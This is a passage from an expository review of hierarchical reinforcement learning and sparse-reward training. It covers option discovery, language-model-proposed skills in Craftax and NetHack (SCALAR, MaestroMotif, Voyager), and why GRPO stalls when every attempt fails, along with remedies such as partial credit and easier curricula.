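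To test the remaining explanation, exploration, the study compared HIRO with two simpler methods that have no higher-level policy. Explore & Exploit trains one agent to earn rewards and another to reach random positions, and at regular intervals it chooses which one acts, picking the reward-seeking agent 80% of the time. Switching Ensemble trains five reward-seeking agents and picks one at random at each interval. Both methods performed about as well as HIRO, except that Explore & Exploit fell short in the block maze and Switching Ensemble fell short in the task with the large block. Keeping the same agent in control for several steps was almost always better than choosing again at every step.

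The ordinary agent's results are good evidence that HIRO's advantage in these tasks came from the experience it collected, but weaker evidence against hierarchy in general. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether the robot could reuse what it had learned in a new task, and they note that other kinds of hierarchy or sparser rewards might give different results. Explore & Exploit also borrowed from the hierarchy, since its exploring agent pursued positions on the map, a kind of subgoal its designers had chosen as sensible. The simpler methods also did worse when their agents shared a network, as HIRO did when its two levels shared one.

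### When exploration is no longer the problem

Other experiments have found that hierarchy helps even when exploration is removed from the comparison. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) studies a hierarchical learner that treats every state it reaches as if it had been the chosen subgoal. This lets it pass information about a reward directly to a state several steps earlier, regardless of the moves in between. In small environments designed to isolate this effect, the hierarchical learner learned better than comparable non-hierarchical agents.

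In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, without exploring. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of simulated robots moving cubes, solving a button puzzle and walking through a maze. None solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube task. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger was not enough to solve them all either.

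To find out why, Park and colleagues used a task like the blind cliff walk, in which a single wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The recorded data covered the whole task, so the learner never had to find the right actions by luck. But an ordinary learner has to pass information back from the goal one position at a time, and small errors build up. With 4,096 positions, that takes 4,096 updates in a row, compared with 64 for a learner that uses 64-step rewards. As the number of positions increased from 256 to 4,096, the ordinary learner's performance fell much sooner than that of the 64-step learner.

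Multi-step rewards also helped on the robot tasks, but a method that also shortened the policy's horizon by having it aim for nearer subgoals generally did best. Nachum's team had also found that multi-step rewards accounted for the training benefit of a hierarchy. The offline results show that a long horizon can remain a serious obstacle even when the learner has all the experience it needs.

A policy may also learn to ignore a distant goal and rely on irrelevant features of its surroundings. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) argues that this can happen because a goal reveals less about the right next action the further away it is. Nearer subgoals would reduce this problem, but only if they are well chosen. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a policy trained on short segments may not be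 the best one for the whole task unless the task has a suitable structure.

### What it costs to find the structure

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists exploration, credit assignment and reuse as the main benefits of hierarchy, and adds two more. An agent that can predict where each option ends can plan far ahead with only a few predictions, so fewer errors accumulate. People may find it easier to understand an agent that decides to "reach the stairs" than one that only sets the forces on its joints.

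The survey also describes trade-offs between performance, the amount of experience an agent needs, and computation. Options cannot improve on the best possible policy, since a policy that chooses single actions can always be optimal. They can only make a good policy easier to find, and they may rule out the best one. In one of the survey's examples, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the movements, but the skill fails when a door is stuck and needs a push and a jiggle.

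Finding good options can also take more experience and computation than solving the task without them. If discovering a set of options takes a million steps and the options then save 50,000 steps per task, the agent must solve 20 tasks to break even. Nachum's experiments did not reuse options across tasks, so they could not show a benefit that grows with the number of tasks. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that agents can make discovery easier by using existing knowledge, either by learning from recorded behaviour or by using a language model to identify useful skills.

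The resources that skills require may help explain why they are still uncommon. Li and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that skills were not used in most of the major successes of reinforcement learning, including programs that beat humans at every Atari game and one that found faster ways to multiply matrices.

### Finding subgoals inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) used recorded behaviour to discover options without labels. They first trained a network to predict the next action in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings showed experts visiting coloured cells in various orders, but did not include their goals or rewards. Even so, a simple classifier could use the trained network's internal activations, the numbers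 it passes from layer to layer, to partly identify which subgoal the expert was pursuing.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a second one, called a metacontroller, to steer it. The metacontroller produces a code z, consisting of eight numbers, and turns it into a matrix U. At a layer in the middle of the frozen network, it changes the activations e to e + Ue. A switch β, between 0 and 1, determines how much the code changes at each step:

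z_t = β_t × (newly proposed code) + (1 − β_t) × z_(t−1).

When β is near 0, the steering stays the same, and when β is near 1, a new code takes over. The metacontroller learned by helping the frozen network predict the experts' actions. It had access to the whole recording during training, because an expert's first few moves often don't reveal which colour it is heading for. A penalty limited how much information the codes could carry. Although the subgoals were unlabelled, the switch learned to change the code almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal.

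In the last stage, called internal RL, a new policy chooses the codes without seeing the future. Each code stays active until the switch ends it, and while a code is active, the frozen network chooses all the individual moves. A code therefore works like an option whose policy is the steered network and whose stopping rule is the switch.

They tested the method in a grid world and with a simulated ant, which had to control its joints as well as find its way.

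| | Grid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| World | 7×7 cells, 8 colours, 4 walls | 4×4 cells, 4 colours, 1 wall |
| One subgoal | Two colours in a fixed order | One colour |
| Recorded tasks | 16, with three subgoals each | 16, with three subgoals each |
| Test task | Six subgoals | Four subgoals |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. Stepping on a wrong colour ended the episode. Every subgoal in the test tasks appeared in the recordings, but none of the transitions between subgoals did. In the grid recordings, for example, the experts never went from colours 0 and 1 straight to colours 2 and 3, as the test required.

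Standard reinforcement learning failed when applied to the pretrained network's moves. Random sampling from that network completed a test task only about once in a million attempts, so a run of a million episodes would produce about one success to learn from. Choosing among subgoals makes success much more likely. The grid task has four possible subgoals and needs six in the right order, so if every code carried out one subgoal perfectly, random choices would succeed once in 4^6, or 4,096, attempts. That would give about 244 successes in a million episodes without any learning.

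Internal RL learned both tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues describe its success rate as high and show it in learning curves, but they don't state a final percentage. The ant's scores are relative to the expert's, and the expert completed the test task 70% of the time, so a perfect score means the ant also completed it 70% of the time.

Three other methods did not succeed within a million episodes. One was CompILE, an earlier program that also discovers subgoals from unlabelled recordings. Another trained the metacontroller and the main network together instead of one after the other. It usually switched only once, at the beginning, and so treated the whole task as a single piece.

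The remaining method chose a new code at every step, and its failure bears on Nachum's conclusion. It started with a higher success rate than the other baselines but could not learn from its successes. The learning algorithm gives every decision in an episode the same credit, based on the final reward. When an episode has up to 100 or 500 decisions, most of that credit is noise, whereas internal RL makes only a handful of decisions that need credit. Multi-step rewards would not have solved this problem, because the algorithm already uses the reward for the whole episode. The hierarchy therefore seems to have helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. A more direct test would be to train an ordinary agent on internal RL's successful episodes, as Nachum's team did with HIRO, but the paper does not include one.

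### How much the recordings supplied

The result shows that a program can find subgoals in unlabelled recordings and combine them in new orders. But the people who made the recordings knew what the subgoals were. In the grid, a program calculated the shortest route through the specified colours. For the ant, Kobayashi and colleagues trained an expert that received directions towards its next target and an extra reward for moving that way. The final stage used only a sparse reward, but the expert had learned its skills with intermediate rewards.

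The metacontroller also needed cleaner recordings than the main network, and it worked better the closer those recordings were to ideal behaviour. For each method, the researchers chose settings, including the strength of the penalty on the codes, by how well the final agent did on the test task. Nobody could choose settings this way for a task that no version of the program had solved. This may not be a serious weakness, since the right subgoals emerged over a wide range of penalty strengths.

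Individual codes steered the ant only moderately well. When the researchers took a code that had earlier led to a particular colour and applied it in the middle of a new run, the ant reached that colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a transition that was missing from the recordings, using a code raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. These codes came from random samples, and reinforcement learning can search for better ones.

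The tasks also fit the method unusually well. A visited colour stays visited, so finishing one subgoal does not undo another, whereas on the Rubik's Cube it often does. Every skill the test required had appeared many times in the recordings, with different skills before and after it, which gave the metacontroller a chance to tell where one skill ended and another began. The experiment does not show what would happen if a task needed a skill that no expert had demonstrated, or one that always appeared as part of the same longer routine. For instance, if the explorer in recordings of Montezuma's Revenge never jumped over the skull, a metacontroller would have no example of that jump to find.

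Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their set-up was controlled, and suggest trying the method on reasoning in language models. The idea is plausible because text contains many examples of people working through problems in stages. But the stages of a proof are harder to separate than visits to coloured cells, and nobody can check whether the training text contains all the steps needed to solve an unsolved problem.

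## Language models proposing skills in Craftax and NetHack

Kobayashi's program could discover only the skills that experts had demonstrated in its recordings. A language model can often name the useful skills in a game without any recordings, because its training text describes similar games. Craftax, the survival game on which Cornelisse trained a policy from scratch, is a good test of this because some of its goals require many steps. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, place a crafting table, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, make a stone pickaxe, mine coal and iron, place a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and then mine the diamond. An agent that explores without guidance has to discover every step by chance, while a language model can list most of them when given a tutorial.

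Such a list might greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search, as a rough count shows. Craftax-Classic, the simpler version of the game, has 17 actions, such as moving one square. If each of the ten skills in the chain took 20 actions, an illustrative figure, a run would consist of 200 actions, and there would be 17^200, or about 10^246, possible runs. If the agent instead made ten choices among the ten named skills, there would be 10^10 possible sequences. If it also knew what each skill requires and used each one once, there would be only 15 possible orders, because only the timing of mining the coal and placing the furnace can vary.

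The actual reduction in search is smaller than these numbers imply, because many sequences of actions lead to a diamond and the agent still has to find the actions within each skill. But ten searches of 20 actions, with a signal at the end of each, are far easier than one search of 200. How much an agent gains depends on whether the model's list is right and how reliably the agent can carry out the skills.

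### Voyager and MaestroMotif

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs. The model proposed a task, wrote a program for it, and revised the program using error messages and reports from the game. Once another copy of GPT-4 judged that the task was complete, Voyager stored the program so that later programs could call it. Voyager made iron tools in all three of its runs and a diamond tool in one. It never made a diamond tool without the stored programs, but a single success in three runs is weak evidence that they helped. The benefit was clearer in a new world, where the stored programs cut the average number of rounds needed to make a diamond pickaxe from 36 to 19. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

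Voyager's skills were programs, whereas *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train skills for NetHack. People described five skills in ordinary language, such as exploring a level or trading with a shopkeeper. For each skill, a language model compared pairs of game situations, and its preferences were used to train a reward function. A larger model then wrote programs that selected which skill to use. The resulting agent reached the Gnomish Mines, a branch of the dungeon, in 46% of games, compared with 9% for an agent that learned the whole task from a single reward function trained in the same way.

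The agent failed to learn most of the five skills when it practised each in separate episodes. An agent that cannot yet explore rarely meets a shopkeeper, so it has little chance to practise trading. When the agent alternated between skills within the same episode, it used the simpler ones to reach places where it could practise the harder ones.

### How SCALAR trains its skills

In MaestroMotif, people chose the skills, and nothing checked the descriptions against what happened in the game. In *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 proposed the skills and corrected them based on what happened when the agent used them.

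GPT-5 first reads a tutorial and specifies what each skill requires, what it uses up and what it achieves. To make an iron pickaxe, for example, the agent needs a table, a furnace, a stone pickaxe and enough wood, iron and coal. Afterwards it has the new pickaxe but less wood, iron and coal. GPT-5 also writes a short program to check whether the skill has succeeded and another to calculate its reward, which can include a small bonus for approaching a useful object. An automatic check discards skills that the agent cannot start and skills that add nothing new. For the diamond task, 8 of the 12 proposals passed.

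A planner then orders the skills by matching what one achieves with what another requires. Later steps undo the subgoal of having wood, since the table and the pickaxes all use it up. The planner therefore adds up the wood needed for the whole chain, much as Korf's tower-builder chooses an order that avoids undoing finished parts.

To train a new skill, the agent carries out the earlier ones until the new skill's requirements are met, then practises from there. It moves on once it succeeds in 30% of attempts. The earlier skills also keep training and receive credit for what happens later. An agent collecting iron can therefore learn not to finish with little health next to a monster, even though that skill's specification covers only getting iron.

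When a new skill first succeeds, GPT-5 compares its specification with ten successful runs. Zabounidis and colleagues give a hypothetical example of why it needs the full record of each run. Suppose an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but GPT-5 specified two. The planner delivers two, and the agent usually fails. Occasionally the agent picks up a third piece nearby and succeeds. A record of only the start and the end would suggest that two pieces were enough, while the full record shows the agent collecting the third. GPT-5 then corrects the requirement, and training of that skill starts again. If a skill never succeeds, GPT-5 looks for missing requirements in the failed runs.

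### Results in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues compared SCALAR with six ordinary reinforcement learning methods, giving each a billion steps. The table shows the success rate on each task, averaged over five runs. The first two tasks are in Craftax-Classic and the others are in the full game.

| Task | Best ordinary learner | SCALAR | Without saved states | Without saved states or corrections |
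|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat a ripe plant | 55.3% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | 46.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.3% |
| Enter the dungeon | 96.5% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 22.9% |
| Unlock the ladder to the Gnomish Mines | 1.9% | 35.0% | 11.5% | 0.4% |
| Enter the Gnomish Mines | 0.0% | 9.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

SCALAR collected a diamond 1.9 times as often as the best ordinary learner. The ordinary learners also earned intermediate rewards, one for each of the game's achievements, including every tool on the way to the diamond. But they earned just as much for achievements unrelated to diamonds, such as making swords, which SCALAR almost never made. GPT-5 selected the relevant subgoals and put them in order. Zabounidis and colleagues report that a version with a single network for all the skills, rewarded for one skill at a time, also beat the standard learner. The order of the rewards therefore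 seems to account for part of the gain, and the separate networks for another part.

The result for the Gnomish Mines, which Craftax borrows from NetHack, depends on the training budget. Cornelisse's policy trained for twenty times as many steps as SCALAR's and reached level 6, several floors below the Mines. SCALAR's list of skills made the Mines reachable much sooner, and all the GPT-5 calls in the reported experiments cost $2.83 in total.

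Restoring saved states, as Go-Explore does, made no difference to the diamond task because the agent can run through the earlier skills quickly, but it was important for the Mines. Before it gets to the Mines, the agent must enter the dungeon, which takes about 500 steps, and then kill eight orcs. It spent almost none of its training on the orcs or the Mines when it had to start every episode from the beginning, but over 60% of its steps on the skill it was trying to learn when it returned to a saved state at least 90% of the time.

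When the agent returned to saved states 99.9% of the time, it did 12 to 18 percentage points better in training than in new worlds, probably because it had adapted to a few particular maps. Another remedy is a network that remembers earlier observations. A version of SCALAR with such a network reached the Mines in 8.2% of games without saved states.

### When a specification is wrong

GPT-5's mistakes in Craftax were mostly about quantities. It estimated that an agent needed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before it could mine a diamond, when 9 wood, 5 stone and 1 iron were enough. It probably relied on Minecraft, where an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron. Overestimates like these waste training on collecting extra materials, though the task remains possible. Without corrections, SCALAR's success rate on diamonds fell from 88.2% to 67.3%.

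A missing requirement does more damage. A plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the agent must eat, drink and sleep to survive that long. The tutorial does not mention this, so GPT-5 left it out. SCALAR ate a ripe plant in over 90% of games with corrections and in none without them.

Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after training, to see how SCALAR would cope with a specification that was no longer true.

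| Change | Ordinary learner (PPO) | SCALAR, old specification | SCALAR, corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Iron pickaxe takes 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Crafting table takes 3 wood instead of 2 | 32.8% | 0.7% | 86.7% |

SCALAR almost never got diamonds when the table required one more piece of wood than the two in its plan, because every later skill depends on the table. The change barely affected the ordinary learner, which had no plan to stop at two pieces and probably collected more wood than it needed. An explicit plan can thus be more fragile than a policy learned without one, but it is also easier to repair, because only one number has to be corrected.

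The reason SCALAR did worse than the ordinary learners at entering the dungeon was different. An agent can get in without fighting the zombies and skeletons above ground, so combat did not appear as a requirement in GPT-5's specifications or in the successful runs. The ordinary learners earned rewards for these fights and became better at surviving in the dungeon. The corrections could not fix this because they are meant to find things an agent must do, and fighting, like the simpler functions in Avida, was helpful but not necessary.

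### Coded skills in NetHack

The agent in SCALAR had to learn every skill, so it is hard to tell how much it gained just from having skills to choose from. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) studied this separately in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* by writing the skills themselves. They gave language models 78 Python programs for doing things in NetHack, such as exploring a level, fighting a monster or putting on boots. Each program works like one of Sutton's options, and stops early if the player loses health or a new monster comes within reach.

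Some agents could use only elementary actions, such as single steps and menu choices, some could use only the skills, and some could use both. All of them had the same software for tracking the map and inventory. The table gives averages for 14 models without any training on the game. Progress is the estimated chance, based on human games, of winning after getting as far as the agent did.

| | Elementary actions | Both | Skills only |
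|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest level reached | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

With skills, the agents made nearly three times as much progress at 86% lower cost, because one decision by the model could cover many moves. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and 3% with elementary actions. It reached the Gnomish Mines in 47% of games with skills and 3% without them. Both come early in a game with more than 50 levels.

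Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning, using changes in the game score as the reward. On average, training got agents with elementary actions 0.38 levels deeper, agents with skills 2.7 levels deeper (7.2 times as much), and agents with both 3.2 levels deeper (8.6 times as much).

Those ratios are for the measure on which skills helped most. In the same paper's figures for progress, agents with skills gained only about 1.5 times as much as agents with only elementary actions, and agents with both gained about 1.7 times as much. Agents with only elementary actions seem to have learned to survive and gain experience without learning to go deeper. The comparison gave every agent the same number of decisions per update, so those with skills saw more of the game. They were still ahead when Cupiał and colleagues compared agents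 by training time.

A better prior helped even when the agents already had skills. Models that first imitated 1,024 games played by a stronger model and then trained with reinforcement learning averaged about 4.9% progress, compared with 3.9% for those that went straight to reinforcement learning.

### When a skill is missing

To test the effect of an incomplete list, Cupiał and colleagues divided the 78 skills into five families and removed one family at a time. They tested an untrained model, Gemma-4-31B, in 64 games for each case. Removing the exploration and navigation skills hurt performance most, since it also removed the skills for using stairs. Agents that could also use elementary actions generally lost less performance, but these actions did not fully make up for the missing skills. Adding single moves to the hallway options helped similarly in Sutton's four rooms.

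In one game, GPT-5 could use both skills and elementary actions. A guard found its character in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold, but none of the 78 skills dropped gold. GPT-5 first tried exploring, which did nothing, and opened some unrelated menus. It then used elementary actions to drop all 650 gold pieces and walk out along the corridor, and went back to the exploration skill. In another case, the ranged combat skill returned a message that the character had nothing to throw. GPT-5 selected a javelin itself, threw it and killed the monster.

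The extra choices can also hurt performance. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B reached an average depth of 2.5 levels with skills alone but only 1.5 when it could also use elementary actions. After training, it reached 4.8 or 4.9 either way. Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama measured the same kind of harm from macro-actions.

### Do ready-made skills hide the hard part?

Zabounidis and colleagues object that programs like Voyager avoid the problem of low-level control. GPT-4 decided when to mine a block, but existing software called Mineflayer handled the movements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were not trying to solve perception or motor control. The objection also applies to the coded skills in NetHack, which contain much of what a beginner has to learn, such as where to search for hidden doors. Cupiał and colleagues improved these skills by watching people and GPT-5 play and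 fixing whatever went wrong. Their experiment measures how useful good skills are once someone has built them, but not how hard it is to find them.

Models did much worse without that help. GPT-5 fell from 47% to 3%, and in the MaestroMotif experiments, a Llama model that chose elementary actions directly reached the Gnomish Mines in 0.1% of games. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the same kind of model had enough knowledge of the game to judge which situations were better, so the difficulty lay in reaching them one keystroke at a time.

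The evidence from Minecraft is less direct. In *LARM*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to choose among skills. With Mineflayer's ready-made skills, it made wooden, stone and iron swords in all 30 attempts at each, and an enchanted diamond sword in 16 of 30. With skills trained by reinforcement learning, it made the wooden sword in 70% of attempts, the stone sword in 40% and the iron sword in 27%. The model chose among skills in both settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate low-level control, although Zabounidis and colleagues cite the work as showing that a model restricted to such control fails entirely at complex tasks. The test conditions also differed in other ways.

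A better explanation for the decline from wood to iron is that long plans often fail when the skills in them are unreliable. A chain of ten independent skills succeeds about 90% of the time if each skill works 99% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each works 90% of the time. A correct list of subgoals therefore helps little until the agent can reach each one reliably.

SCALAR answers the objection better than Voyager does, because its agents learned every movement by reinforcement learning. They did have some help with perception, since each agent received a list of its possessions, a small map and the positions of the nearest blocks and monsters instead of an image. GPT-5's specifications could refer only to a fixed set of such facts. The ordinary learners received the same information, so it does not explain SCALAR's advantage, but a robot in a kitchen would not be given it.

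Newer models depend less on skills that people have written for them. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let coding agents play NetHack using elementary actions, sent in batches of up to 30, with no game-specific skills. The agents could write programs to search a complete log of their play. The best single game reached 25.7% progress, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. When an agent played five games in a row with the same random seed and kept its log, the best reached 40.8%. These figures are for the best games, not averages, so they can't be compared with the 1.98% that Cupiał and colleagues report for skills. But they show that a strong model can make substantial progress without a library of NetHack skills.

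GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software to win NetHack, which greatly weakens the objection that people had already done the hard part. However, players have been writing about NetHack for decades, and Craftax resembles Minecraft closely enough that GPT-5 got the chain from wood to diamond broadly right and mainly had to correct the amounts. Zabounidis and colleagues did not test a world where that chain would be wrong, for example one where stone tools are useless and getting iron requires an object that no tutorial mentions. In such a world, the agent might never produce the first successful run from which a model could learn its mistake.

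## Training language models on problems they never solve

When a skill in Craftax never succeeded, GPT-5 could read the failed runs and look for a missing requirement. Language models usually train on maths and programming problems without such a step. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and the model learns from the differences between its own answers, so it has nothing to learn from when all of them are wrong. Two studies from 2025 began with models in this position and seem to disagree about the remedy. In one, partial credit took a model from no successes to nearly perfect results. In the other, several kinds of partial credit failed, but adding easier problems worked.

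### Why sixteen failures cancel out

The standard algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the words of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With 16 attempts, the advantages are:

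| Right answers | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1/16 | +15/16 | −1/16 |
| 8 | 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the problem has no effect on the model. (Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, but these advantages stay 0.) *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of these problems the dead zone.

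A model with a reasonable pass rate rarely fails every attempt at a problem. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that all 16 attempts fail 18.5% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and 2.8% of the time if each has a 20% chance. At much lower pass rates, all the attempts fail in nearly every group.

When every answer in a group is wrong, the training signal is zero because each answer is compared with the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed scale instead, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a group of failures pushes the model away from the answers it gave. The paper proves that this push, on average, raises the chance of success, as long as that chance is not exactly zero and the model's weights can change it. However, the average push shrinks along with the chance of success. If one answer in a million is right, ruling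 out sixteen wrong ones gives almost no information about which one is right.

### Partial credit in Manufactoria

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted problems that a language model could not have seen in its training data. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch depending on that colour, or add a colour to the back. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as blue-red-red-red, and reject all others.

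The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters and solved no HAS puzzle in 128 attempts. In one published example, it planned sensible stages, waiting for a blue and then for each red. But its program rejected the tape at the first colour that did not fit, instead of restarting its search for the pattern.

Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 attempts in all. Sun and colleagues compared three kinds of reward:

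- **Full passes only.** A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Training made no progress.
- **Share of tests passed.** The reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
- **Share of tests passed, then full passes only.** They used the second reward as a warm-up and then switched to the first. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. The rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the model went on to solve all the puzzles in a separate test set.

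Training with partial credit probably stalled because a HAS program can pass many tests without finding the pattern. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test in which rejection is correct. Partial credit also gives a perfect program only slightly more reward than one that fails a single test. After the switch, if only one program in a group of 16 is perfect, it has an advantage of +15/16 and each of the others has −1/16.

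The long flat stretch may have included some full passes. If one attempt in 10,000 passed fully, 450 steps would include about 35 full passes, and at one in 1,000 they would include about 350. Either rate would look like zero on a chart. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues likewise found that the number of groups containing a success predicted whether a model would learn. The HAS puzzles also require patterns of different lengths, so the model may have learned the shorter ones first, although Sun and colleagues do not report the order.

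They call the sudden rise "grokking", which usually means that a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to handle new ones. Here, even the success rate on the training puzzles was flat before the rise. The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on HAS, and with the original model on another Manufactoria family and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. Replaying earlier successes to the model made the rise come sooner but slowed later improvement. Showing it which tests it had failed also made the rise come sooner but made training less stable.

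The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, in which the program must put given colours at the front of the tape. The program can add colours only at the back, so it has to add a marker, then the new colours, and then move the old colours behind them one at a time until the marker reaches the front. Partial credit helps little here, because a program that only adds the new colours at the back produces the right tape only in special cases, such as when the tape starts empty. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all.

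Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles. They trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. REGEX, the first intermediate family, involves checking whether a tape matches a pattern. The model trained on REGEX then mastered HAS almost completely. COMPR, the second, involves reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the number is large enough. The model trained on COMPR never got beyond a low pass rate on HAS. Shared structure mattered as well as difficulty, as in Arthur and Polak's circuits.

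### Easier graphs

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a simpler task. A model receives the list of links in a star-shaped graph, which has several branches leading out from a centre. It must write down the route from the centre to the end of one branch. The hard version has ten branches, and each route has ten nodes.

A model that could follow a branch without mistakes would find the right one about one time in ten by choosing at random. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, found no correct route during training, so it presumably had trouble following the links as well as choosing the branch. As expected, a variant of GRPO that rewarded only correct routes taught it nothing. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried three methods designed to get more out of rare rewards:

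- **Finer credit assignment.** VinePPO pauses an answer after each step and has the model finish it several times. The step earns credit if the finished answers succeed more often after it than before it. Since none of them ever succeeded, every step earned 0 − 0 = 0.
- **Rewards for progress.** This method works in a similar way but has a different model, called the prover, finish the answers. It also produced only zeros, until Prakash and Buvanesh supplied provers that could solve 65% or 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the steps or more then earned nonzero credit, but the model still failed, and its answers often collapsed into repeated characters.
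- **Diversity.** Best-of-N training rewards a model for getting at least one of N answers right, in the hope that it will try more varied ones. When nearly every answer is wrong, however, the method penalises failures very heavily. This also led to repeated characters. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model prevented the collapse, but the model still did not learn.

All three methods worked on small graphs with three branches and routes of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer training updates on these graphs than ordinary training did. The methods could therefore make better use of successes but could not produce the first one.

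Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to rewarding only correct routes and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportions.

| Graphs added to the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard ones? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 5 branches, routes of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches, routes of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches, routes of 2 nodes | No |
| All three easier kinds | Yes |

When trained on the two-branch graphs, the model often explored only two branches before answering, which is enough for those graphs but not for ones with ten. When trained on the two-node routes, it learned to look up a single link but never to go back and try another branch. Only the graphs with five branches and five nodes required it both to follow a long branch and to search several of them. After training on these graphs alone, the model solved about 65% of the hard ones, a rate that gives GRPO plenty of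 successes to learn from.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including all the easy problems, because it can be difficult to tell in advance which ones will help. In a post about the same work, they say that training the model on a stronger model's correct answers before reinforcement learning also helped (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025).

### Why partial credit worked in only one study

The two studies gave partial credit for different things. In Manufactoria, the credit came from running the program, so a half-right program could earn half the reward even if the model had never written a perfect one. In VinePPO, a step's credit was an estimate of how much it improved the chance of final success. The estimate came from having the model finish the solution several times and checking the final answers, so a correct step earned credit only if some of those attempts succeeded.

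Prakash and Buvanesh could have given credit of the first kind on the graph task, for example for each valid link in a route, but they did not test this. A later experiment suggests that information about partial progress would have helped. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model that initially earned almost no reward on a similar star-graph task. With reinforcement learning alone, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps. In another run, a second language model read feedback on where each route had gone wrong and rewrote the instructions in the prompt, and the reward began to rise after about 50 steps. The model solved only a few problems with the new instructions at first, but those successes provided the reward that reinforcement learning needed to improve it further.

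The source of the credit does not fully explain the difference in results, because the model in the graph study failed even though the better provers produced nonzero credit. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training, but they did not test this. The studies also differ in model size and in the number of attempts per problem (16 in Manufactoria and five in the graph task), and nobody has tried both sets of methods on both tasks.

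The results conflict less than they seem to. Partial credit alone did not solve HAS either. It made full passes common enough for the model to learn from the ordinary reward, and the easier graphs did the same for the hard ones. In both studies, some easier problems helped the model learn the hard ones and others did not, depending on whether they required the same skill.

Even when a model sometimes succeeds, assigning credit step by step may not be worth the extra computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored steps by having a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly complete its partial answers, as VinePPO does. These completions made up 91% of the text the model generated. The method learned more per update than GRPO, but it ended 14.3 percentage points below GRPO when both generated the same amount of text, and 7.8 points below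 when both trained for the same time.

When a correct solution is available, a trainer can also give the model the beginning of it. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does this and adjusts how much of the solution the model sees, so that some attempts succeed and others fail. Salimans and Chen similarly started their agent near the end of a recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge.

### How progress passes from short problems to long ones

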